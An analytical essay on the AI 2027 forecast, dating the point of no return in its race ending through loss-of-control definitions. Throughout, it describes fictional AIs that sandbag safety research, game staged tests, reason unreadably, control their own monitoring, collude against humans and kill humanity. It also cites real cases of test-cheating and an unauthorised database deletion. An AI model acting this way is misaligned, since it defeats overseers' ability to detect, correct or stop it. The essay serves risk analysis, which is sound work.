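# The point of no return in the AI 2027 race ending

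## The scenario, its characters and its two endings

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a forecast in the form of a story. Their research group, the AI Futures Project, published it on 3 April 2025. It describes, month by month, how artificial intelligence might develop from mid-2025 until AI systems outperform people at every kind of mental work, and how companies and governments respond. The story splits in October 2027. In the race ending, an American company keeps using an AI that its own safety researchers suspect of working against them, and in mid-2030 a descendant of that AI kills nearly everyone on Earth. In the slowdown ending, the company stops using the AI, and people stay in charge.

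By the time the killing begins in the race ending, nobody can prevent it, so people must have lost the ability to turn back at some earlier step. The candidates run from a committee vote in October 2027 to a treaty in 2029. Choosing between them depends on the order of events, who still controls what at each point, and how reliable the scenario's account is.

### How the authors wrote it

Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. In 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in which he anticipated sweeping American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the group's material as a readable story.

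The *AI 2027* team started from the present day, wrote the period up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next and wrote that until they reached an ending. They discarded the draft and started again many times, until they had a version they found plausible. They drew on trend lines for computing power and test scores, and on wargames. The *AI 2027* website mentions about 25 of these tabletop exercises, along with comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work.

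The race ending was written first, and AI 2027 says its writers were not aiming for any particular outcome. They then returned to the same branching point and looked for the most likely path on which people remain in control. The race ending is therefore the one they thought most plausible, while the slowdown ending is the one they thought most plausible given that things turn out better.

AI 2027 says that its goal is predictive accuracy and that it is not a recommendation. It rejects many of the choices people make in both endings, although it considers slowing down the better choice at the fork. It acknowledges that much of the work is guesswork, and the forecast becomes less certain as the story goes on. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends existing trends. During 2027, AI begins to speed up AI research, and the scenario says events could plausibly run about five times slower or faster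 than it describes. From October 2027, it guesses at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

Every candidate for the point of no return falls in the last and least certain part of the scenario, so the race ending is poor evidence about when people would lose control of a real AI. It describes one way this could happen, in enough detail that a reader can check whether each step follows from the one before.

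### The companies and their AIs

OpenBrain is a fictional American company that leads the AI field, with its rivals three to nine months behind. AI 2027 uses an invented company to avoid singling out a real one. DeepCent is OpenBrain's Chinese counterpart, also fictional. By 2027 the Chinese government has pooled the country's best researchers and almost all its AI computing power to support DeepCent.

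OpenBrain names its systems in sequence. Four of them matter for the endings.

| System | Appears | Ability | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Almost as good as top human experts at building and running experiments | Mostly as intended, with a habit of flattering its users |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Writes code better, faster and more cheaply than the best human programmer | Misaligned, but not plotting against the company |
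| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Better at AI research than any human | Adversarially misaligned |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Far beyond the best human researcher, and quick to learn other fields | Makes the world safe for Agent-4 |

The last column refers to the Spec, OpenBrain's written statement of the goals, rules and principles that its AIs are meant to follow. OpenBrain can train an AI on the Spec, but it cannot look inside the AI to confirm that the training worked. It can only observe that the AI seems to be following the rules so far. AI 2027 calls an AI misaligned when it has not absorbed the Spec in the right way.

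Agent-4 becomes misaligned without anyone intending it. Its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions the training process cannot tell an honest claim from one that only looks honest. Agent-4 ends up with whatever goals score best, which amount to advancing AI research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown. AI 2027 compares Agent-4 to a chief executive who wants profit and treats regulation as a nuisance.

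Agent-3 hides its failures and tells people what they want to hear, but it does not reflect much on its goals and has no plan against OpenBrain. Agent-4 is "adversarially misaligned", meaning that it understands its goals differ from OpenBrain's and plans against the company. It deliberately underperforms on the small share of safety research that might expose it, so from September 2027 the people in charge are examining a system that manipulates what they find.

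Most of this happens out of public view. OpenBrain relies on internal deployment, which means using its strongest AIs inside the company before or without releasing them. The public gets only Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3, in July 2027, and first hears of Agent-4 from a newspaper in October.

### How fast research moves

AI 2027 uses a progress multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up research. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week with AI help as it would in a week and a half without it. The figure covers everything that takes time in research, including waiting for experiments to run. In the scenario, it rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 with Agent-2 in January 2027, then to 10 in June, 25 in August and about 50 in September.

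The multiplier applies only to better algorithms, which account for about half of normal AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which continues at its usual pace, so a multiplier of 10 makes AI progress as a whole only about 5 times faster. The multiplier is also relative to the pace of human researchers, so a higher one brings research to the same limits sooner. If human researchers halved the cost of training a certain model every year, a multiplier of 100 would halve it every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the easy gains ran out.

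A multiplier of 50 means roughly a year of algorithmic progress every week. If a committee took a month to investigate a warning about an AI while research continued, the research would have advanced by about four years by the time the committee reported. Much of the argument over when people lose control depends on this gap between how fast research moves and how fast institutions decide.

### The balance of power in October 2027

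OpenBrain holds 20% of the world's AI computing power and DeepCent 10%. American companies together hold 70%. The White House has a contingency plan to seize the data centres of OpenBrain's domestic rivals under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Seizing them would raise OpenBrain's share to 50%. The United States is vulnerable because Taiwan makes more than 80% of its AI chips.

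America's lead is much smaller when measured in time. Chinese spies stole Agent-2 in February 2027, and DeepCent is now only two months behind. People who want to keep using Agent-4 cite this gap, since a two-month pause would erase the lead unless China paused too. People who want to stop could cite the computing figures, which suggest that America could fall behind and catch up again, but nobody in the story makes that case before the vote.

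A second imbalance is inside OpenBrain, between Agent-4 and the researchers trying to align it. About 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are running, each thinking at about 50 times human speed. Perhaps ten researchers specialise in aligning such systems, with many copies of Agent-3 to help them.

### The race ending, step by step

- October 2027: After a whistleblower leaks the safety team's warning, an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.
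- November 2027: Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 instead of the Spec, and OpenBrain deploys it internally.
- November 2027: China offers large concessions for a treaty to pause AI development, and the American President turns it down.
- December 2027: Agent-5 becomes a constant adviser to senior officials, in what the authors call probably the last month with any plausible chance of human control.
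- 2028: Agent-5 secretly agrees with DeepCent's AI that each will support the other's interests against people.
- Mid-2028: OpenBrain has released Agent-5 to the public, and the monitoring system no longer works.
- Late 2028: Factories in special economic zones, which Agent-5 manages, turn out a million robots a month.
- 2029: America and China end their arms race by replacing both countries' AIs with a shared successor, Consensus-1, which inherits the goals of the AIs that designed it.
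- Late 2029: Robot zones spread around the world, and people realise that the AIs could overpower them.
- Early 2030: The robot economy runs out of room, and Consensus-1 obtains permission to expand into areas where people live.
- Mid-2030: Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, and drones kill the survivors.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds successors whose reasoning people can read. By 2030 superintelligent AI still runs most of the world's work, but a small group of American officials and executives controls it.

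### How the authors' dates have moved

In a November 2025 note, the authors explained that the year in the title had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (an AI about as capable as people across the board). Their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, the level Agent-3 reaches in March 2027, was 2030.

The dates slipped further during 2025. In July the authors revised their model and pushed its median back by a year and a half, though they kept 2027 as a serious possibility. By the turn of the year, Kokotajlo estimated that an "automated coder" would arrive in late 2029, meaning an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software.

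In 2026 the forecasts changed direction. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's automated-coder date to mid-2028, mainly because the length of coding task that AIs could complete was doubling about every four months, faster than the three had assumed. In August, they reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter.

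The big change came on 10 November 2026. Five days earlier METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years (possibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translated this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, five months ahead of the scenario. That figure covers overall progress, so it is not directly comparable with the scenario's multiplier, which covers only algorithms. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

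All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher, the milestone that Agent-4 represents, to arrive in 2027. They define it as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Extending the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027. Extending companies' own reports of how much AI helps their staff gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's figure, has a median of February 2027. In the scenario, it arrives in August 2027. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down, and the authors are calling for an industry-wide pause.

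The evidence for this update is weaker than its confidence suggests. Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data before publication, so outsiders cannot check the central estimate. METR also inferred the speed-up from scores on well-specified tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam looked at how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google and found it far behind the scenario. From June to October, he writes, the length of real task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than projected. Both findings could be true, since real work is less clearly specified than tests. But the scenario depends on AI being able to do real work, because Agent-4 has to run a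 company's research.

In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a middle position. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks it unlikely but realistic that humanity could pass a point of no return that year. Lifland is more worried, and fears that people might lose control of their future within three to twelve months.

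## What counts as a point of no return

The killing in the race ending happens in mid-2030. The last chance to prevent it is harder to date, because that depends on what counts as a chance. Kokotajlo had worked on that question five years before *AI 2027*.

### Kokotajlo's definition

In 2020 Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover* that anyone trying to prevent an AI takeover should plan around "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". He called this the point of no return and thought it might come years before anyone deploys a superhuman AI. Most people instead picture a takeover as the day AIs hold political power, giving orders and controlling the use of force. Kokotajlo raised the issue because it kept coming up when people discussed their careers. Someone who trains for years to work on AI safety may finish after the work has stopped being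 useful, even if no AI has yet seized power.

In one of his three examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it and other groups will soon build their own. There is no time to convince them of the danger, so they will release an unaligned AI, and only another unaligned AI would be strong enough to oppose it. An unaligned AI might take years to conquer the world, but the outcome is already settled.

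In another example, many weaker AIs have spread through the economy, and their abilities are improving much faster than the methods for making them safe. The AIs earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. People wish they had built a political movement earlier, when resistance was weaker.

In the remaining example, an AI that is good at little except persuasion has damaged public reasoning so badly that nobody can get governments or AI companies to take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo added that the people working on AI risk might fall out with one another or become worse at finding the truth.

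No AI holds political power in any of these cases. Kokotajlo supported the idea with a remark by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Ord drew a comparison with climate change, whose effects lag so far behind their causes that the world could pass the point of no return well before the worst damage. He advised people to focus on the period when they can still act rather than on the date of the disaster.

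Ord's 10% estimate of AI risk is also the chance that humanity loses control of its future, whether or not anyone dies at the time. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he put the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, and the chance that they then fail to stay in charge of their future at 20%. Multiplying the two gives the 10%.

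### The objection that no single date exists

Kokotajlo ended his essay, *The date of AI Takeover*, with the caveat that influence over the future might fade over several years and might already have begun to fade. A critic in the comments thought this should have been the main point, because a point of no return only makes sense relative to a particular way of intervening.

The critic gave the example of a one-kilogram ball, which gains 9.8 units of momentum (kilogram-metres per second) each second it falls. If the only way to stop it is a net that can absorb up to 19.6 units, the ball passes its point of no return after two seconds. With a net twice as strong, it does so after four. The point of no return depends on the net as well as the ball, so nobody can use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

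The critic also argued that anyone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo should think most of the chance was already lost, some of it when OpenAI was founded and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment. On this view, the chance shrank through many small losses, and choosing one of them as the point of no return is arbitrary.

Kokotajlo replied that his definition already referred to a "we", a group of people with a certain amount of influence. He also measured the loss against the influence that group has now, so past losses cannot count. The point of no return comes when the group loses most of its remaining influence. He offered to add a line describing the idea as a simplified model but did not think the essay needed much more. Another commenter defended the core of the idea, arguing that people's ability to prevent a disaster declines well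 before the disaster happens and that plans that ignore this will fail.

The critic is right that the date depends on who is acting and with what means, and Kokotajlo largely conceded this. The objection matters less for the race ending, because the story describes who controls the data centres, who can give orders and what they know at each step. A reader can therefore ask how many options each step removes without assuming that one date is right for every group and plan.

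"People" here means those who could order or force a stop at a given date, along with anyone who could persuade them. "Recovery" means that people can again decide what AI does, whether or not they decide well. So the slowdown ending counts as a recovery, even though a small group of officials and executives ends up in charge.

### Notice, decide, succeed

To reverse course, people have to see the danger, choose to stop, and then carry it out. The chance of recovery at any date is the product of three probabilities:

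chance of recovery = P(notice) × P(decide, given notice) × P(succeed, given decision)

Each of Kokotajlo's examples mainly undermines a different part of this. The confined AI that nobody can align makes people unlikely to succeed. The profitable AIs in the economy make them unlikely to decide to act. Persuasion tools that ruin public reasoning stop people from noticing, or stop those who have noticed from convincing others.

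In the week of the Oversight Committee's vote in October 2027, the safety team's warning has leaked, so the chance that decision-makers notice the danger might be 0.9. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) The committee is closely divided, so the chance that it decides to stop might be 0.5. OpenBrain still runs the computers that Agent-4 needs, but an AI that plans against the company may have prepared for a shutdown, so the chance that a shutdown works might be 0.7. The chance that all three happen is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.315, or about 32%.

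The chance of recovery can't be higher than the lowest of the three probabilities. If OpenBrain made both detection and shutdown perfect, the chance would still be only 50%, because the committee might vote the other way. If it instead won over the whole committee and left the other two probabilities unchanged, the chance would be 63%. On these figures, better monitoring would improve the chance of recovery the least.

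The probabilities are conditional because each of the three steps affects the next. People are more likely to decide to act if they noticed the danger through an AI's open attack than through a worrying memo. Their chance of success then depends on what they decide to do, such as pausing for a week or shutting the AI down permanently.

The formula leaves out luck. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips and slow AI development even if nobody had noticed that Agent-4 was dangerous. Such events add a little to the true chance of recovery at every step, but nobody can plan on them.

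### Why a date needs a threshold

Dating the point of no return requires a threshold below which the chance of recovery is too small to matter, because that chance never falls to exactly zero. One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay pointed out that, in the most extreme sense of "could", people could always type out the code for a safe superintelligence.

Kokotajlo's definition sets a threshold with the word "significantly", but he gave no number. *AI 2027* uses "plausible" in the same way when it dates the last chance of human control to December 2027. The choice of number can move the date a long way, as an invented sequence of five steps shows. The figures in that sequence are not estimates for the race ending.

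| Step | Notice | Decide | Succeed | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 32% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.8% |

People pass the point of no return at step 2 if the threshold is 20%, at step 3 if it is 5%, and at step 5 if it is 1%. Readers who agree on every number in the table could therefore still name different dates if they use different thresholds.

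A threshold can also be relative, as Kokotajlo's reply to his critic implies, since he measured the loss against the influence people have today. If the point of no return comes when the chance of recovery falls to a tenth of its starting value, the threshold in this example is about 3%, and people cross it at step 3. The choice between a fixed and a relative threshold matters most to pessimists. Someone who thinks the chance is already only 4% would have to say that the point of no return has passed if the threshold is fixed at 5%, but could say it is still ahead if the threshold is relative.

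Small chances of recovery can also add up. Ten independent 5% chances would give people a 40% chance of recovering at least once. The chances would rarely be independent, because whatever keeps a government from acting at one step, such as fear of falling behind China, usually still applies at the next. Even so, a 5% chance at one step can matter if many more steps follow.

### When people can no longer stop, and when they no longer will

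The phrase "point of no return" has two common readings. It can mean that people could no longer stop the AIs even if they tried. It can also mean that people would no longer try, even though trying might work.

Whether people could stop the AIs depends only on the chance of success, but whether they would depends on all three probabilities. In the table, with a threshold of 5%, people lose the ability to stop the AIs at step 5, when the chance of success falls to 1% from 20% at step 4. The full chance of recovery is already below the threshold at step 3, at 2%. Between those steps, a determined attempt would have a real chance of working, but almost certainly nobody will make one.

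For the same threshold, counting people's willingness to act as well as their ability puts the point of no return at the same date or an earlier one. The full chance of recovery is the chance that an attempt would succeed, multiplied by the chances that people notice the problem and act on it, so it is never higher than the chance of success alone. The two dates coincide only if people would be nearly certain to notice and act.

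A good objection to the earlier date is that governments and the public can change their minds. If people might become willing to stop again, they have not passed a point of no return. In the table, both noticing and deciding therefore become more likely at steps 4 and 5, as they might when the danger becomes obvious. But by then the chance of success has collapsed, so renewed willingness to stop comes too late.

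The point of no return is the date after which the chance falls below the threshold and stays there, so a low chance at one step is not enough. Anyone who claims that people passed it while they still had the power to stop must explain why those people would not change their minds in time. One possible explanation is that AIs shape the information and advice people use to make decisions. Another is that people come to depend on AI so heavily that stopping becomes more disruptive every month.

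The later date is easier to check because it depends on physical facts, such as who controls the power supply and whether AIs can run factories without human labour. The earlier date requires a prediction about politics. Someone who picks the October vote as the point of no return and someone who picks the robot factories may agree about every event in the story and differ only in which of the two meanings they use.

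### How recent work defines loss of control

AI researchers and policymakers usually discuss the same worry as "loss of control", and their definitions differ mainly over whether people can get control back. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, used the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition instead describes regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition and bases its emergency plan on whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It also notes that even if regaining control is impossible, the result need not be extinction, since humanity could survive in a bad situation that lasts indefinitely.

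That difference matters under the three-part test. If regaining control is impossible, the chance of success is close to zero. If it requires extreme sacrifices, people might well succeed, but they have to be willing to make those sacrifices, so the main effect is to lower the chance that they decide to try. The 2026 definition covers both the date when people can no longer stop and at least part of the period when they still could but probably will not.

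The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a much lower bar. It concerns people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this arguably covers events that have already happened. For example, a coding AI deleted a company's live database after its users had told it to change nothing. People regained control easily, so the event falls outside the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition.

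Stix and colleagues instead proposed three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes harm that people can contain fairly easily and that costs less than about $1.4 billion. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and judged only 12 concrete enough to graph by severity (how many people a scenario harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

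That graph cannot show a point of no return. The researchers measured both severity and persistence by economic cost, and because the scenarios included so little information about persistence, they used the same estimate for both. Every scenario that causes little damage therefore also appears easy to reverse. But in the race ending, after people have lost their chance to stop the AIs, the economy booms for a time and almost nobody is hurt. The researchers also left out human disempowerment, in which people survive without control over their future, because its effects are so uncertain. In the race ending, people are in that state before the killing begins.

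Stix and colleagues also describe a "state of vulnerability", which comes closer. In this state, AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control if misalignment or an ordinary malfunction triggers it. They think society will probably reach this state but could remain in it indefinitely by preventing the trigger, so it is a warning stage and not yet a point of no return. OpenBrain is in a worse position by September 2027, because Agent-4 is already misaligned.

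Other recent work supports the critic's view that control can be lost by degrees. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) contrasts the older view that a system is either under control or not with one in which losses of control vary in severity and duration. It cites the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group that grades warnings from 0 to 5 and counts control as lost when operators cannot prevent unwanted outcomes or return the system to an earlier safe state. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) separates active loss of control, where an AI undermines the people in charge, from passive loss, where people stop meaningfully overseeing it. Passive loss is close to the reading on which people would no longer try. The two can occur together, since an AI that wants to escape control benefits when people stop checking it.

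Agreeing on a definition of the point of no return would not be enough to date it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is difficult to judge how capable AI systems must be before they are likely enough to undermine control that governments should require safeguards. Even if governments agreed on a level, they might not be able to tell when an AI had reached it, because its abilities could combine in ways that researchers do not yet understand.

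## Decisions before October 2027 that narrowed the choice

When the Oversight Committee meets in October 2027, the United States is about two months ahead of China. The committee has little direct evidence of what Agent-4 wants, and no outside expert has studied the system. Agent-4 also runs OpenBrain's network defences. Each of these problems comes from a decision made between February and September.

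### The theft of Agent-2

In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal the weights of an OpenBrain model (the file of learned numbers that makes up the AI), but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders wait for a better model than Agent-1 and steal Agent-2 in February 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine thieves using an insider's administrator credentials to copy about 4% of the roughly three-terabyte file from each of some 25 servers in under two hours.

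OpenBrain could have made the theft of Agent-2 much harder without slowing its research much. About 5% of its staff work on security, but management mostly stops them from adopting policies that would slow research. After the theft, OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres, at what Kokotajlo and colleagues call a "relatively low penalty to progress". Stealing Agent-3 would then take more than three months, partly because the model is about ten terabytes. Agent-2 is less than a third as big, so with the same measure, stealing it might have taken a month, which would still have given the company time to react. Complete protection would have slowed research far more, because data centres that train a model together have to exchange weights quickly.

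The theft leaves the committee less time. Kokotajlo told the podcast interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that such a theft was "quite plausible". But the theft explains only part of China's progress. A spy who stays in the project until August also tells Beijing how Agent-3 works and what OpenBrain plans for Agent-4. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) treats protecting weights and protecting algorithmic secrets as separate problems. Closing network connections doesn't stop someone from passing on a simple idea in conversation.

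The two-month figure also understates the American lead. In August, DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's computing power and a progress multiplier of 10, against OpenBrain's 25. It would probably need more than two months to make the progress that OpenBrain made in two. In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, released in 2026, Lifland said that a two-month lead is very large when AI is improving this fast.

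### Reasoning that people cannot read

In March 2027 OpenBrain builds Agent-3 to think in a form that people cannot read. The AIs of 2025 wrote their intermediate reasoning as text, called a chain of thought, and researchers could read it to get a good idea of what an AI was thinking.

The AIs wrote their thoughts down because a language model can get information from its later layers back to its earlier ones only through the tokens it produces, which are words or parts of words. The model passes information through its layers once for each token, so if it needs more steps of reasoning than it has layers, it must write something down and read it again. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, about as much as one of the numbers the model uses internally.

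Agent-3 sends its internal state, a list of several thousand numbers, back to its early layers. This state can carry over 1,000 times more information than a token. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it "neuralese". Agent-3's long-term memory works the same way. To find out what Agent-3 is thinking, researchers have to ask it for a translation or try to interpret the numbers with limited tools.

Because Agent-4 does not reason in English, the committee in October lacks what could have been its best evidence, a record of Agent-4's plan in its own words. The case against Agent-4 relies partly on probes, which are detectors that scan its internal activity for signs that it is thinking about deception or takeover. Executives can dismiss the probes' warnings because they are sometimes false alarms. The safety team also finds that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random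 noise to it, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain trains a model called Safer-1 to think in English and avoids rewarding it for thoughts that merely look good. Safer-1 has a progress multiplier of 20, while Agent-4 has reached 70, so Safer-1 needs a month to do what Agent-4 does in about nine days. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but its overseers would notice any substantial plotting. The loss of capability might have been quite different in March, since OpenBrain uses Agent-4's help to train Safer-1 in October.

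Researchers at Meta had published a version of neuralese in 2024, but when the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues knew of no leading company that used it in its best models. They thought the gains were still too small to justify the less efficient training, but expected the trade-off to look much better by April 2027. Ordinary training is efficient because the text already exists, so a model can practise predicting every word of a sentence at once, whereas with neuralese each step has to wait for the one before.

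Kokotajlo and colleagues described other ways for AIs' reasoning to become unreadable. Companies might train AIs to think in compact artificial languages, or reward thoughts that look nice until the AIs learn to hide messages in harmless-looking text. In one OpenAI training run, models cheated on their tests, and researchers caught them partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their reasoning. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the AIs that first automate AI research still think in mostly honest English.

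This evidence is from spring 2025, so it can't show how readable the best models still are in late 2026. If they are still readable, real safety teams have a source of evidence that OpenBrain's team lacks.

### Agent-3 helps to align Agent-4

In April 2027 OpenBrain's safety team plans to align Agent-3 with existing methods, confirm that this has worked, and then use Agent-3 to help align its successor. The check is inconclusive because Agent-3's behaviour fits the theory that it has absorbed the Spec, but also fits the theories that it will behave differently when circumstances change or that it is plotting and waiting. Most people in the project assume the best because they have no specific evidence for the alternatives, and the company goes ahead with the plan.

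The team has reason to be cautious. It has deliberately built misaligned models and tried to correct them with its own techniques, and the worst of them behaved well during training and testing but very differently in use. OpenBrain can therefore learn little about Agent-3 from good test results.

Agent-3 later takes charge of testing Agent-4. It sets up staged opportunities to misbehave, but they are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so Agent-4 recognises them and behaves well. The tests are poor because Agent-3 doesn't think very carefully about giving people an accurate picture, not because it is trying to protect Agent-4. By October the committee has reassuring test results, but they are weak evidence that Agent-4 is aligned. The safety team wants to fall back on Agent-3, whose own alignment nobody has confirmed.

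It is hard to say how much OpenBrain would have lost by waiting, because nobody had a method that could settle the question. By June, it would have lost about nine months of algorithmic progress for each month it worked without AI help. People working alone might not have produced an aligned Agent-4 either. In *AI 2027*, the copies of Agent-3 do try, to some extent, to align Agent-4 to the Spec. They fail for much the same reasons as OpenBrain's employees, who struggle to tell success from failure and whose managers are reluctant to give up performance for safety.

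### A smaller circle of people who know

In January 2027 about 200 OpenBrain employees and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do. Of those employees, 140 work on making the AIs more capable and ten on alignment. In May the company's defence contract requires everyone who works on its models to have a security clearance. The project sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and people sympathetic to AI safety, who it fears might become whistleblowers.

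Foreign governments and outside testers have little access to OpenBrain's models. OpenBrain had promised to let the UK's AI safety institute examine its models before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment, so the institute doesn't see Agent-3 in the spring. In August the White House gives close allies limited access to some isolated copies of Agent-3, mainly to build goodwill in case of a conflict with China. Outside testers never get Agent-4, but they do examine Agent-3-mini, the weaker public version, a week before its release in July. They find that it could help amateurs design a biological weapon.

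Because outside researchers did not get wider access in May, the committee in October hears mainly from OpenBrain's own staff, who disagree. In the slowdown ending, the company quickly vets several dozen outside alignment researchers, which quintuples its alignment expertise, and the larger team soon finds enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Wider access in May would have required some weeks of vetting and increased the risk of leaks.

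In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Kokotajlo argued that companies and governments exaggerate that risk. He pointed out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. Similarly, in the scenario, China has spies inside OpenBrain while London knows almost nothing. Kokotajlo used to fear that openness would speed up the race, but he now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway.

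He proposed that companies give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use, and publish their reasons for thinking the models safe. He thought this could bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem, though he was less sure of these policies than of his diagnosis. The Manhattan Project is evidence that secrecy may fail against a determined rival. But openness could help that rival, especially if it revealed research ideas that the rival's spies had missed.

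In 2025 Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. Outsiders in 2026 sometimes learn more than the British do in the story. METR's researchers were able to study AI's effect on Anthropic's work from inside the company, although Anthropic's redactions prevent anyone else from checking their estimate. That was one visit to one company, so it is weak evidence of what other companies disclose.

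### Agent-4 guards the company

By September, Agent-4 runs much of OpenBrain's daily work and its cybersecurity. It is better at hacking than any person, and the company fears another Chinese theft. Some copies watch the network for suspicious traffic, others search for weaknesses, and a third group repairs them.

This makes it harder for the committee to trust what it sees or to be sure that its orders will work. Agent-3 still checks every line of code, but Agent-4 is much smarter. Monitoring the AI's thinking also takes a lot of computing power. Kokotajlo and colleagues calculate that if OpenBrain used 1% of its computing power on a monitor that needed a tenth as much to run as Agent-4, it could check about a tenth of Agent-4's computation. They think it more likely than not that Agent-4 could gain full administrative control of some of the servers it runs on and alter what people see on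 their screens. Officials had agreed in August to build an emergency shutdown system for the data centres, but Agent-4 now guards the network around the data centres.

OpenBrain could have kept Agent-4 out of network security, or let it look for weaknesses while other systems watched the network. Either choice would have weakened the company's defences against China, which had already stolen from it once. This would have raised the risk of another theft but not caused a known loss of research time.

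Agent-4's position inside the company also gives it much less reason to escape. Lifland told AXRP that an escaped AI would have far fewer chips than the company it had left, and might get caught. An AI that stays can win the trust of the company and then of the government. A security team that watches only for escapes could miss an AI that stays and builds trust.

### Whether the race had already settled the vote

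OpenBrain repeatedly chooses speed over safety, usually out of fear of China. When its American rivals ask for regulation to slow it down in July, the President is already on its side. A committee with the same fears would probably make the same choice in October, but people had not necessarily lost before the vote.

Lifland's account of writing the slowdown ending partly supports this view. The team tried to write a version that would still work if alignment took longer than two or three months, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. The race remains intense even in the published version, and Lifland agreed that people in it are luckier than they should be. Kokotajlo also called it a "terrifying path" in his interview with Rodriguez.

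But Lifland puts the point of no return in "late 2027 or end of 2027", around or after the vote. The committee splits 6–4, so two changed votes would reverse the result. In the slowdown ending, which starts from the same situation, people undo most of the earlier decisions within weeks. They bring in outside researchers, return to readable reasoning and stop using Agent-4. They cannot undo the theft, so they make up for it by taking over the computing power of OpenBrain's American rivals. In the scenario, then, the earlier decisions make recovery harder without ruling it out. The same people wrote both endings, so this is evidence of what they find plausible and doesn't prove that a real committee would have a free choice.

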